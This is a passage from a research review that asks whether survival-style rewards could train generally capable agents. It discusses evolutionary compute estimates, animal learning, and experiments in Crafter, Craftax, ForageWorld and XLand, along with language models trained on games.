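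Researchers also disagree about whether there were any hard steps. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, allows for long delays between a biological innovation and its effects on the planet, such as the time oxygen took to build up after photosynthesis began producing it. From this version of the model, Watson infers two or three steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were none, and that complex life appeared late because Earth's surface took billions of years to become suitable for it. They describe this as a testable alternative to Carter's model and do not claim to have disproved it.

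Most candidates for hard steps, such as the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis and complex cells, have little to do with learning. An engineer who builds an agent on a computer can skip these three. However, all eight earlier proposals that Mills and colleagues compare also include the appearance of *Homo sapiens* or something close to it. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step is likely in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. That one step could still be the step from an ape's intelligence to a human's, which would matter most.

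### How much computation evolution used

Even if evolution is a reliable route to intelligence, it may be too slow to copy. In a 2020 forecast of AI progress, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation all animal brains had performed since the first neurons. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, quotes the calculation. Cotra assumed that our average ancestor was about as capable as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time:

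$$10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \times 10^{21}\ \text{animals} \times 10^{4}\ \text{operations per second} = 10^{41}\ \text{operations}$$

Shulman and Bostrom had earlier counted neurons instead of animals. They estimated that a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to repeat a billion years of evolution in one year. (Their lowest assumptions multiply out to about 10³⁴, not 10³¹.) *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft by Ahuja and Schmidt from a 2023 project, collects later revisions of Cotra's figure, including one by Ege Erdil and one by a blogger called meanderingmoose, and adds a new one.

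| Estimate | What it counts | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Activity of all nervous systems, with nematodes as the average | 10⁴¹ |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years, simulated in more or less detail | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Erdil | Energy Earth received from the Sun, converted into computation at the physical limit of efficiency | 10⁴⁵ |
| Ahuja and Schmidt | The same energy, converted at the efficiency of a human body or brain | 2 × 10⁴⁰ or 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
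| meanderingmoose | A molecular simulation of the whole Earth | 10⁶⁰ |

By comparison, the largest training run that the research group Epoch AI listed in mid-2026, for the language model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ is about 200 trillion times larger. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs would reach 10⁴¹ operations in about 20 years.

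Sempere's main objection is that Cotra left out the computation needed to simulate the world the animals lived in. How much this matters depends on how detailed that world has to be. Running a game like Minecraft for the whole period would add about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, which is negligible beside 10⁴¹, whereas simulating molecules would take far more computation than simulating the brains. As with Silver and colleagues' "rich" environment, nobody knows how much detail is enough.

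Observation selection could also raise the estimate. If Earth was unusually lucky, repeating its history once would probably fail, so Erdil suggests allowing for up to a million times more computation. But Shulman and Bostrom expect engineers to need much less computation by avoiding evolution's waste. Much of natural selection acts on traits such as resistance to parasites, and mutations that have always been fatal keep recurring. They say avoiding this waste could reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵, and that they have no good way to tell which.

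Cotra weighted this estimate at only 10 per cent in the overall forecast, which put human-level AI in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) judges that date about twenty years too late, mainly because Cotra underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. The evolutionary figure contributed little to the error, and faster progress with other methods doesn't make it easier to repeat evolution.

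### Evolution and learning within a lifetime

On Cotra's assumptions, a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 10²⁴ in 30 years. That is 10¹⁷ times smaller than the figure for evolution. According to Epoch AI, Cotra treated the lifetime and evolution figures as separate answers to the question of how much computation it took to "train" a human brain. The right answer depends on how much a newborn has already inherited from its ancestors.

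*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) describes an individual's development as a process inside evolution. During development, the individual learns from experience. Evolution changes the state in which individuals start and how they learn. Only evolution depends directly on survival and reproduction, since individuals learn from the drives that evolution has given them.

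A reinforcement learning run works like the inner process, because a single agent learns from rewards. But the forager starts with none of an animal's instincts or drives, so its training also has to provide what evolution provided for animals. Training is also more like evolution in that each of the forager's many simulated lives begins with everything it learned in the earlier ones, though no animal inherits its parents' learned connections.

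Evolution passes on much less information than a training run does, which may affect how general the resulting intelligence is. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, far too little to record the strength of every connection in a brain. Natural selection could therefore favour compact ways of learning, but it could not store a lifetime of detailed knowledge for the next generation. A training run keeps the strength of every connection in the network. If the forager's island is always the same, training can fill the network with facts about that island without making the forager a good learner.

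A LessWrong discussion, *Why is neuron count of human brain relevant to AI timelines*, defends the comparison with an individual brain on different grounds. It cites evidence that trained networks and brains represent some things in similar ways, while nothing inside a network corresponds to the history of a species. This argument is reasonable as a claim about what training produces, but it is less informative about how training produces it, and the discussion acknowledges that brains and networks learn differently.

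### What animals learn from

Research on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, provides the closest link between animal learning and reinforcement learning. Many learning algorithms adjust their value function $V$ by using a prediction error:

$$\text{error} = r + \gamma V(\text{next state}) - V(\text{current state})$$

If the forager unexpectedly finds a berry worth 5, the error is 5. Once it has learned that the sound of a stream means berries, the error occurs when it hears the stream, and the berry itself causes none. If it then finds no berry, the error is −5 (ignoring discounting). In 1997, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues described the same pattern in monkeys. The monkeys' dopamine neurons responded at first to unexpected juice and later to the signal that announced it. They became less active when the expected juice did not come.

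Dupoux and colleagues cite this work as an example of how animals acquire habits. For goal-directed behaviour, they use other kinds of model that involve planning and predictions about the world. The dopamine findings are good evidence that brains learn from something like a reward signal. They don't show that such learning is enough for general intelligence, or that the signal represents survival.

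Some animal learning doesn't depend on an immediate bodily need. A University of Oxford lecture handout describes a 1950 study by Harry Harlow in which rhesus monkeys received a puzzle with six catches, clasps and levers that had to be moved in the right order. The monkeys worked at it until they could solve it accurately, and they improved much as animals do when they learn for food or water. Octopuses touch clams more when they are hungry, but they explore toys just as eagerly when they are full.

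Defenders of a single survival reward can say that exploring helps an animal stay alive in the long run. That is probably why curiosity evolved. But a monkey is born curious, so it doesn't have to discover the long-term value of exploring from its own survival. An agent with only a survival reward would have to discover that value itself, unless a designer added an internal reward for exploring.

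Animals also learn by observing. Dupoux and colleagues note that six-month-old babies can distinguish the faces of individual monkeys as well as those of individual people. By nine months they have specialised in human faces and lost much of their ability with monkeys. This change seems to come from what they see, not from rewards for particular actions. Toddlers also imitate other people and follow spoken instructions. These examples are compatible with Silver and colleagues' hypothesis, but they show that a reward signal is only part of how animals learn.

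Watkins, who devised the well-known Q-learning algorithm, goes further in his lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning and Animal Learning* and questions whether reinforcement learning adequately explains how animals learn. He points out that an animal's final behaviour is often innate. He also mentions instinctual drift, in which a trained animal slips back into instinctive behaviour even when it loses the reward by doing so. Sheep get into dangerous places that they can't get out of, and Watkins observes that they have no general concept of going into reverse. Sheep have evidently survived natural selection without that concept.

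In *What's Next if Reward is Enough?*, Rajagopal (2023) starts from Silver and colleagues' hypothesis and looks to animals for what an agent would need besides a simple reward. The candidates include curiosity, attention to the parts of a situation that matter for a task, learning from others, and meta-learning (getting better at learning). Dupoux and colleagues want to add a controller that decides when an agent should observe, when it should act and what it should learn from. They say human engineers make most of these decisions in current AI systems.

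All of these additions are compatible with a survival reward, and a powerful enough learner might develop some of them on its own. Animals provide little evidence that it would, because they inherit the beginnings of all of them. Dupoux and colleagues propose finding the controller and the agent's starting state through a search modelled on evolution. The agent would learn during each simulated life, and the search would improve how the agent learns from one life to the next.

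## Experiments with agents trained from scratch in survival worlds

David Ackley and Michael Littman ran a small evolutionary search for reward functions in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991). Their simulated creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat and carnivores to avoid, and each inherited two neural networks. One network rated the creature's current situation and stayed fixed for life. The other chose actions, and it learned during the creature's life to bring about situations that the first network rated highly. Creatures died when they starved or were killed by predators, and those that gathered enough energy had offspring, with mutations. Ackley and Littman did not write a reward function or rank the creatures themselves.

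Populations that both evolved and learned generally lasted longer than populations that did only one. In one long-lived population, early generations seem to have learned to approach plants because they inherited a high rating for them. Later generations approached plants from birth. Evolution can therefore produce a useful reward inside a simulation. But Ackley and Littman tested only whether a population lasted in the world where it had evolved, so their results provide little evidence about general ability.

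### Death and reproduction in place of a reward

Later experiments removed the reward. In *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an organism starts as a small neural network that acts at random and either survives and copies itself or dies. The first world is a survival version of CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. Progress is measured by the organisms' average lifespan, so success in this world would show only that they had become better at balancing the pole.

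*Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) describes a much larger world, a grid of 200 by 400 cells in which thousands of agents compete for food. An agent's energy determines when it can reproduce and when it dies. The researchers set no tasks because they wanted to see what would arise unprompted, and they studied the population's behaviour afterwards. This is a good way to discover surprising behaviour but a poor way to measure general ability, because nobody defined success or failure in advance.

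*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes a reward function that lets agents maximise their evolutionary fitness by learning. The function is meant for any world in which replicators compete for a limited resource.

Strannegård, Engsner and colleagues (2021), in *The Ecosystem Path to General AI*, combine evolution and learning in a simulator called Ecotwin. Each animal has a "happiness" value that depends on its energy and some of its senses, and its reward at each step is the change in that value. In one simulation, the numbers of deer, wolves and patches of grass rose and fell in the predator-prey cycles that ecologists expect. In another, tiny crustaceans called copepods stayed in deep, dark water by day, where krill could not easily see them, and rose at night to feed. Strannegård and colleagues present both results as natural phenomena that emerged without hardwiring.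 But they made the copepods' happiness depend on light as well as energy, so the reward may have directly produced part of the daily migration.

A third simulation illustrates that an agent can't learn from its own death. Goats could inherit reflexes against eating certain grasses. The gene for avoiding a deadly red grass came to dominate the population. The gene for avoiding a yellow grass, which was harmful but not deadly, gave no clear advantage, because goats could learn to avoid that grass themselves.

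### How much of Crafter's reward is for survival

Most research on learning to survive uses ready-made games. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The player has levels of health, food, water and rest. It has to eat, drink, sleep in safe places and fight off zombies, and it can mine stone, make tools and eventually collect a diamond. Each episode takes place in a new, randomly generated world and ends when the player dies or after 10,000 steps.

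Crafter rewards the agent mostly for unlocking achievements, though it looks like a survival task. The agent receives 1 point the first time it unlocks each of 22 achievements in an episode, such as placing a table or collecting coal. It also loses 0.1 for every point of health it loses and gains 0.1 for every point it regains. Over a whole life, these changes add up to 0.1 times the difference between final and initial health. The player has at most nine points of health, so the health penalty for dying is at most 0.9, which is less than the reward for one achievement.

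Some achievements concern survival, such as drinking water or waking up after a safe sleep, but the agent is rewarded for each only once. An agent that by step 1,000 had unlocked every achievement it was capable of would earn almost nothing more by living for another 9,000 steps. Staying alive matters in Crafter mainly because it gives the agent time to collect achievements, just as Toda's fungus-eater had to stay alive to collect uranium.

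In Hafner's tests, the best agent earned an average of 9.0 points per episode after a million steps of training, compared with 14.3 for human experts and 2.1 for random actions. Hafner also saw agents build tunnels, bridges, shelters and plantations while pursuing the reward.

Agents have since outscored those human players. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduced Craftax-Classic, a rewrite of Crafter that runs about 250 times faster. An agent trained in it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, earned about 90 per cent of the maximum reward after a billion steps, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor. The agent in *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* earned 69.66 per cent after only a million steps, compared with 65.0 per cent for humans.

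These agents are better at collecting achievements than at staying alive. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) examines a PPO agent after 10 billion steps of training in Craftax-Classic. The agent could unlock almost every achievement, although it collected a diamond in only 35 per cent of episodes. In 10,000 new episodes, it survived a median of 632 steps and reached the 10,000-step limit only five times. It may have been unable to live longer, but its reward also gave it little incentive to learn how.

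### Craftax and its dungeons

Since Craftax-Classic had become easy, Matthews and colleagues also built a harder game, Craftax, with nine floors, 19 kinds of creature and 65 achievements. Each floor requires different tactics. Potion effects change at random in every episode, so an agent has to relearn them each time.

In early tests of Craftax, each achievement was worth 1 point, and agents learned to avoid the dungeons because they usually died soon after entering. Matthews and colleagues therefore made the harder achievements worth 3, 5 or 8 points, for a maximum total of 226. An agent rewarded only for staying alive would have even less reason to enter the dungeons, however much it could learn there, because the surface already provides food and water.

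Even with the larger rewards, progress has been slow for agents that start from nothing. According to *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025), the best of them averaged 18 per cent of the maximum reward in November 2025. With only a million steps of training, the agent in *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) earned 7.09 per cent. Matthews and colleagues had also found that ten times more training barely helped. (Systems that draw on human data do much better: a language model earns 51.4 per cent in *GlyphBench* (2026), and a program written by coding agents reaches the last floor in about half of all worlds in Gallego (2026), *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax*.)

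In *SCALAR*, Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained six standard agents for a billion steps each. The best entered the first dungeon in 96.5 per cent of episodes, but none ever reached the floor below it, the Gnomish Mines, because they first had to kill eight orcs. The mines are also completely dark until the agent places torches (*CODE-SHARP*, 2026). When Zabounidis and colleagues had a language model divide the game into skills and trained a separate policy for each, their agent reached the mines in 9.1 per cent of episodes.

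Agents also lost abilities as their rewards improved. In Matthews and colleagues' experiments, the agent with a memory became the best at reaching the dungeon, but it defeated fewer zombies as training went on, because zombies live only on the surface. It ignored growing and eating plants altogether. This would be expected if maximising a reward favours dropping abilities that bring in less reward than the agent could earn without them.

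### What agents learned in ForageWorld

ForageWorld comes much closer to testing a survival reward. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) made it by adapting Craftax to resemble the life of a foraging animal. The agent starts in the middle of a 96-by-96-square arena and can see only the 9 by 11 squares around it. Cows appear at fixed places and wander off. After eating the cows in one place, the agent has to find others and come back later. Lakes never run dry. Predators appear near the food and chase the agent when they see it. The agent can sleep only when its energy is below half, and it can't move while asleep.

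Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the agent a reward of 0.5 per step when its health, food, drink and energy are all above 5, about half their maximum, and 0.2 less for each one below. By this formula, the reward stays positive until three have fallen below 5, although they describe it as positive only when all four are above. The agent receives no reward for exploring, making tools or killing predators.

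The main agents learned with PPO and had a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step in a memory of 512 numbers. Each agent trained for three billion steps, with a new random arena in every episode. Simmons-Edler and colleagues then switched off learning and studied the agent's behaviour in arenas it had never seen. Even the best agents usually died before the limit of 100,000 steps.

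Early in training, agents stayed near the starting point and waited for food to come to them. After about 20,000 rounds of training, a little under halfway through, they began to travel much further, make more tools and balance food against water. (The default settings also removed most of the network's connections at step 20,000, which may have affected the timing.)

In a new arena, a trained agent first explored in widening loops that turned around the starting point, much as desert ants search for a lost nest. It then made direct trips back to places where it had found food. On average it ate once every 95 steps and slept about a quarter of the time. The trips depended on memory, and agents without it got stuck in small loops and died much sooner. Fighting seems to have mattered less, because agents that could not hurt predators survived about as long by avoiding them.

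Simmons-Edler and colleagues analysed 7,978 cases in which an agent might have returned to a known patch of food, looking at the moment 50 steps before it ate. They fitted a statistical model to find out which features of a patch's history made a return more or less likely:

| Feature of the patch | Coefficient | Effect on returning |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the last visit | −0.60 | Less likely if long ago |
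| Number of cows seen there | 0.53 | More likely |
| Uncertainty about position there | 0.09 | Slightly more likely |
| Encounters with predators | −0.09 | Slightly less likely |
| Amount already eaten there | −0.08 | Slightly less likely |
| Closeness to water | 0.01 | No clear effect |

The agents therefore took several things into account at once, but the model explains only a small part of their choices. Its reported fit implies that it typically gave the actual outcome a probability of about 53 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

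### Whether the agents had a map

To find out what the agents remembered, Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a linear formula that used the network's 512 numbers to estimate an agent's distance from its starting point at earlier and later times. They fitted it to the first three-quarters of each episode and tested it on the last quarter. For times up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future, the formula was more accurate than a baseline derived from the agents' average movement. The discount factor of 0.99 gives a similar time horizon for reward, about 100 steps by the usual rule of thumb.

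Simmons-Edler and colleagues take this as evidence of memory and planning in an agent given no map or model of the world. The evidence for memory is strong, but the evidence for planning is weaker, because a formula could predict an agent's later position from its current position, direction and habits even if the agent had no plan. Moving the food or blocking a path would be a better test, since an agent with a plan should change its route as soon as it discovers the change, without having to learn a new habit.

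A more serious problem for the claim that survival rewards produce maps is that the agents were also trained to predict their own position relative to where they had started. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed this second objective, the formula did no better than chance, and the agents performed worse in large arenas, though not in small ones. So the survival reward alone did not produce a map that this method could detect. It may still have produced much of the behaviour, because the agents' movements looked similar with and without the second objective. Perhaps an agent needs a good sense of position only when food is far away, or perhaps it stored its position in a form that a linear formula can't recover.

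In *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability*, Hayes (2026) looked for similar information in a much smaller task. The agent had 40 steps to collect three resources on a grid of 49 squares while avoiding three threats and keeping its energy up. Its internal state early in an episode helped to predict whether it would succeed. Given one successful and one failed episode, the best predictor ranked them correctly about 80 per cent of the time. Hayes could also tell from the agent's internal state whether its energy was low, even after leaving out the features that described energy directly. This is less surprising than finding a map, because the agent could sense its energy at every step, whereas an agent in ForageWorld has to work out its position from its own movements.

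All ForageWorld arenas have the same size, orientation and rules. The tests show that the agents could handle new instances of their task, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues did not test them on a different task.

### Homeostatic agents with bodies and partners

In a grid world, an agent can move with a single action, whereas an animal first has to learn to control its body. Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi gave a simulated legged robot this problem in *Synthesising integrated robot behaviour through reinforcement learning for homeostasis* (2024). Its homeostatic reward depended on its energy and motor temperature. The robot learned to walk to food, to rest when its motors were too hot and to shiver when they were too cold. Unlike Milosevic and colleagues' humanoid, this robot learned to walk because it had to reach food. The result supports the idea that one simple kind of reward can bring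 together several skills, although all of these skills served the same two bodily needs.

Social behaviour is a harder test, since Silver and colleagues expect it to arise from a reward unrelated to other agents. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, built a world based on experiments with capuchin monkeys. One agent had access to food and could eat it or pass it to a partner that had none. When the agent's reward depended only on its own energy, it hardly ever shared, even if it could see that its partner was hungry. It shared reliably only when Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to its own, so that the partner's hunger directly reduced its reward. They found the same in two slightly larger worlds where agents could move around.

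Here the ability came from the designers' reward, but the worlds were very small and the partner could do little in return. The form of the reward may matter too. In the first world, the episode ended for both agents if either went hungry for too long. A homeostatic reward doesn't penalise an early end, because an agent with no unmet needs has nothing more to gain. A reward of 1 per step alive would penalise it, and would probably have given the agent a selfish reason to keep its partner fed.

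### Agents trained against opponents or on many tasks

Some of the most varied behaviour in agents trained from scratch came from experiments that did not reward survival. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had two teams of agents play hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders gained 1 point if all of them were out of the seekers' sight and lost 1 point otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite.

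Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers then learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the search began. Next, the seekers found a way to ride on top of boxes, which the designers had not expected, and the hiders learned to lock the boxes too. The reward and the rules stayed the same, but each team faced new problems because the other kept improving. Baker and colleagues also retrained the hiders on five new tests of memory and building. On three of them, the hiders learned faster or did better in the end than the comparison agents.

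Competition does not always have this effect. In *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, Fanti (2023) built a physical world with boxes, healing items, weapons and a safe zone that gradually shrinks to nothing. In the least competitive version, each agent's only reward was 1 point per step alive. Fanti notes that attacking others brings no great advantage in this version as long as the safe zone has enough room. Across all versions, agents developed only some simple strategies. This was a master's thesis, presumably with far less training than OpenAI's experiment, so it doesn't show that a survival reward was what limited the agents.

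In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), DeepMind varied the tasks directly. Its XLand agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 simulated worlds. Each agent's input included its current goal, such as being near a purple ball or staying out of an opponent's sight. After training, the agents earned some reward on every test task that a human could solve, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that they had never played.

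AdA (2023), a successor to the XLand agents, had to discover rules such as what happens when two objects touch. It had several attempts at each task and kept its memory between them, so it could improve without any change to its network. On new tasks, it adapted about as quickly as human players. Training it on a larger set of tasks made it better at adapting.

Later projects have made it possible to do this kind of research with much less compute. Matthews and colleagues compare Craftax with XLand-MiniGrid, a fast grid version of XLand with a very wide range of simple tasks. They see XLand-MiniGrid as a test of broad generalisation and Craftax as a test of deep exploration. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) studies agents with many goals in Craftax-Classic. After a billion steps, one agent could collect nine pieces of wood 98 per cent of the time and make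 a stone pickaxe 91 per cent of the time, but never made an iron pickaxe.

A PPO agent trained on the ordinary reward for the same number of steps collects a diamond in about 35 per cent of episodes, so it must sometimes make the iron pickaxe needed to mine one. But the agent with many goals used a different algorithm, PQN, and Zabounidis and colleagues' basic PQN agent never collected a diamond on the ordinary reward either. The failure may therefore be due more to the algorithm than to the number of goals.

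### Why mastery of one world can fail in a slightly different one

A policy can earn a high return during training by relying on a coincidence. Suppose the forager trains on ten islands and notices 5,000 landmarks that have nothing to do with food. If each landmark has an even chance of being on the same side as the berries on each island, about five will be on the correct side on all ten. A forager that follows one of these will always choose the correct side in training, but will do no better than chance on an eleventh island. With 20 training islands, the expected number of such landmarks falls to about 0.005.

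Karl Cobbe and colleagues measured this effect in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020) using Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games they created with an unlimited supply of random levels. They trained agents on different numbers of levels. Agents trained on a few hundred levels often did very well on those and much worse on new ones. In some games, the gap closed only after training on about 10,000 levels. Each game's reward was the same regardless of the number of training levels, so the improvement came from the variety of levels.

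In another test, Cobbe and colleagues always presented the levels in the same order during training. The agents seemed to progress well through the sequence, but they had learned almost nothing that helped when the levels came in a random order. Older benchmarks could hide this problem. Hafner points out that Atari games are so predictable that an agent can roughly memorise a sequence of actions.

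However, training on many levels protects an agent only against changes in what varied between them. Every world in Craftax-Classic has a different map but the same recipes for making tools. Zabounidis and colleagues changed one recipe at a time and measured how often a PPO agent still collected a diamond:

| Change to the recipes | Episodes with a diamond |
|---|---|
| None | 34.8% |
| Iron pickaxe needs two pieces of iron, not one | 5.1% |
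| Iron pickaxe needs two pieces of wood | 14.8% |
| Iron sword needs three pieces of iron | 3.1% |
| Table needs three pieces of wood | 32.8% |

Changing the recipe for the iron sword hurt the agent's performance most, even though the agent doesn't need the sword to collect a diamond. Presumably it had learned to make the sword as part of a fixed routine. A person who knew what each tool was for would have skipped the sword. The agent had practised in an enormous number of worlds, but it never had a reason to check which materials a tool requires. The agents in ForageWorld might have a similar weakness, since their arenas never differed in size or orientation.

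### Whether breadth comes from the reward or the world

Procgen and hide-and-seek suggest that the world matters most, because agents with an unchanging reward became more capable as their levels or opponents became more varied. *PACE* (2026) compares five ways of choosing an agent's training mazes. Average success ranged from 52 to 93 per cent in one unfamiliar maze and from 45 to 97 per cent in another. The method that did worst in the first maze did best in the second, although results varied a lot between training runs. The choice of training worlds can therefore affect what an agent learns in ways that are hard to predict, even when the total amount of training is the same.

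Agents can learn some of the same skills without a reward from the game. In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), an agent in Craftax-Classic gathers wood and stone, makes tools, builds a furnace and defeats an enemy. This supports Silver and colleagues' view that the choice of reward may matter little in a rich world. But the training objective relied on an encoder whose only input was the agent's inventory, so the designers had in effect steered it towards collecting and making things. Hafner's agents trained on curiosity alone had done little better than random ones after a million steps, though they trained for far less time.

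Other results show that the reward matters too. Larger rewards for harder achievements led agents to enter the dungeons in Craftax, and Yoshida and Man's agents shared food only after their reward was changed. A broad reward can also have useful side effects. Zabounidis and colleagues' own agent trained only on the skills it needed to go deeper, so it never practised fighting on the surface. It entered the first dungeon in 58 per cent of episodes, whereas most of the standard agents, which earned points for every kind of achievement, did so in more than 85 per cent. Zabounidis and colleagues think the standard agents had learned fighting skills that helped them survive there.

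None of these comparisons separates the two causes, because the experiments also differ in their algorithms, their amounts of training and what they tested. A better experiment would vary the reward and the world independently. Some of its four combinations already have a rough counterpart:

| | Same rules in every episode | Rules that change between episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Survival-like reward | ForageWorld | No close match |
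| Many goals, given as input | *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* | AdA |

All four groups would need the same network, learning algorithm and number of training steps. The researchers would then give every agent a new goal in a world with new rules and measure how much practice it needed compared with an untrained agent. If agents with a survival reward and changing rules learned as quickly as those trained on many goals, varied worlds would be enough to produce fast learning, and the argument for survival rewards would have its best support so far. If only the agents trained on many goals learned quickly, their breadth would depend on the goals that designers had chosen.

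A fifth group should receive a reward for something trivial, such as standing on green squares, in the same changing worlds. Any agent may learn useful things from seeing many worlds, so comparison with this group would show how much of the improvement comes from the survival reward. The rule changes would also have to affect the agent's chances of staying alive. If the forager could live on the berries near its starting point under every set of rules, it would have little reason to learn the rules, just as a Craftax agent with enough food and water has little reason to enter the dungeons.

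## Experiments that train language models on games and survival

Researchers can't meaningfully test the ForageWorld agents on algebra, because those agents know nothing outside their own world. They can measure transfer directly in a language model by training it on a game and then testing its mathematics, but pretraining makes the result harder to interpret. A language model controlling the forager would already know that berries can be food, that strange ones may be poisonous and that winter follows autumn. If its mathematics improved after training on the island, it might have learned something new there, or the training might only have helped it use what it had already learned from text.

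Three recent experiments bear on the survival argument, although none of them rewards a model simply for staying alive.

### Snake and a rotation puzzle

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, which accepts images and text, on two games. They call their method ViGaL, for visual game learning. In the first game, a version of Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a ten-by-ten board, and a snake dies if it hits the edge, itself or its rival. In the second, the model sees two pictures of an object and must say whether the object has turned by 90 or 180 degrees.

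The model trained on about 36,000 single board positions from Snake, not whole games. For each position, it had to name the best next move and the moves that would kill the snake. It received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for using the right format. The instructions put staying alive ahead of collecting apples, so survival helped define the correct answer. But the model was rewarded for judging moves, and a bad move had no later consequences for it.

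Xie and colleagues then tested the model on problems that combine text with images. They compared it with the original model and with MM-Eureka, a version of the same model that other researchers had trained on mathematics:

| Test (average score, %) | Original model | Trained on both games | MM-Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 47.7 | 50.6 | 50.1 |
| Geometry | 44.8 | 57.1 | 28.4 |
| Arithmetic about scenes of 3D blocks | 54.9 | 81.7 | 79.3 |
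| College-level questions in six disciplines | 45.7 | 47.7 | 46.4 |

The model improved on all four without seeing a mathematics problem during this training. Its lead over MM-Eureka in geometry is less impressive than it looks, because it comes entirely from one of two tests. MM-Eureka scored 3.8 per cent on that test, compared with 45.6 per cent for the original model, and may have scored so low because of trouble with the format of the answers. MM-Eureka was slightly ahead on the other test.

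The gains partly matched the content of the games. Training on Snake helped more with coordinates, and training on rotation helped more with angles and lengths. This fits the idea that transfer depends on structure the tasks share. The model also improved at Atari games it had not practised. Its total score over seven games rose from 1,253 to 2,251, although 700 of the extra points came from Ms. Pac-Man.

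Xie and colleagues repeated the Snake training with one feature changed at a time:

| Training on Snake | Mathematics | Block scenes | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.7 | 54.9 | 44.8 |
| Full method | 49.4 | 82.6 | 55.0 |
| Without hints in the prompt | 48.0 | 80.4 | 50.1 |
| Naming only the best move | 48.2 | 80.4 | 50.2 |
| Random moves marked as correct | 47.5 | 55.4 | 47.5 |
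| Imitating correct answers, no reinforcement learning | 38.0 | 71.5 | 32.1 |

Another language model, GPT-4o, wrote the hints, which gave advice such as finding the nearest apple by counting squares across and up. The average of the three scores rose by 13.2 points, and the hints account for 2.8 of them. (The 2.8 comes from the paper's table; its text gives 1.9.) The hints account for most of the gain in mathematics, where the score rose by 1.7 points with them and only 0.3 without them. Some of the apparent transfer from a game to mathematics may therefore come from the mathematical advice in the hints.

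A control model trained with random labels practised on the same boards and wrote the same kind of answers, but its rewards were unrelated to good play. It hardly improved, so the feedback about moves mattered. Requiring the model to name the deadly moves as well as the best one added 2.7 points on average. This may be because attention to danger is useful in other tasks, or only because the harder task led the model to reason at greater length.

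### A hundred games

The training experiment in *GlyphBench* used a smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, and a far wider variety of games. It trained the model on 100 games shown as grids of text characters, including puzzles, mazes, arcade games, dungeons and short tasks from Craftax. The model acted over many turns, so its early moves affected what it faced later. Every game had a total reward between −1 and 1. After 100 updates, each based on 1,024 episodes, the model's average total reward on new instances of the same games had risen from 0.012 to 0.319.

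The researchers then tested the model on Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles that a program generates and checks. They used 100 problems of each of 31 kinds, with three attempts at each problem. For comparison, they trained two more copies of the base model with the same algorithm, one on 100 mathematics problems and the other on 100 programming problems. Accuracy was 56.04 per cent for the base model, 58.98 after training on programming, 62.29 after mathematics and 63.48 after games.

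The model trained on games scored 1.19 points higher than the one trained on mathematics, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.38 to 2.02. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of problems but not in training, because the researchers trained each model only once. The games also had an advantage in variety, because each kept producing new instances, whereas the mathematics training reused the same 100 problems and its progress soon levelled off.

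Part of the improvement over the base model may come from learning to finish answers within the limit of 32,768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The base model hit this limit in 22.55 per cent of its attempts, compared with 6.54 per cent after training on games, and the average answer shrank from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. The game training allowed only 4,096 tokens per turn, which may have encouraged shorter answers. The 16-point drop in answers that hit the limit is large enough that it could have contributed to the rise in accuracy of about 7 points. It can't explain why games did better than mathematics, though, since mathematics training also produced fewer unfinished answers.

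The models' ranking also depends on how one measures success. With limits of about 2,000 or 8,000 tokens, the model trained on mathematics was ahead. At the longest limit, it solved 74.74 per cent of the problems at least once in three attempts, and the model trained on games solved 74.19 per cent. This difference is well within the margin of error.

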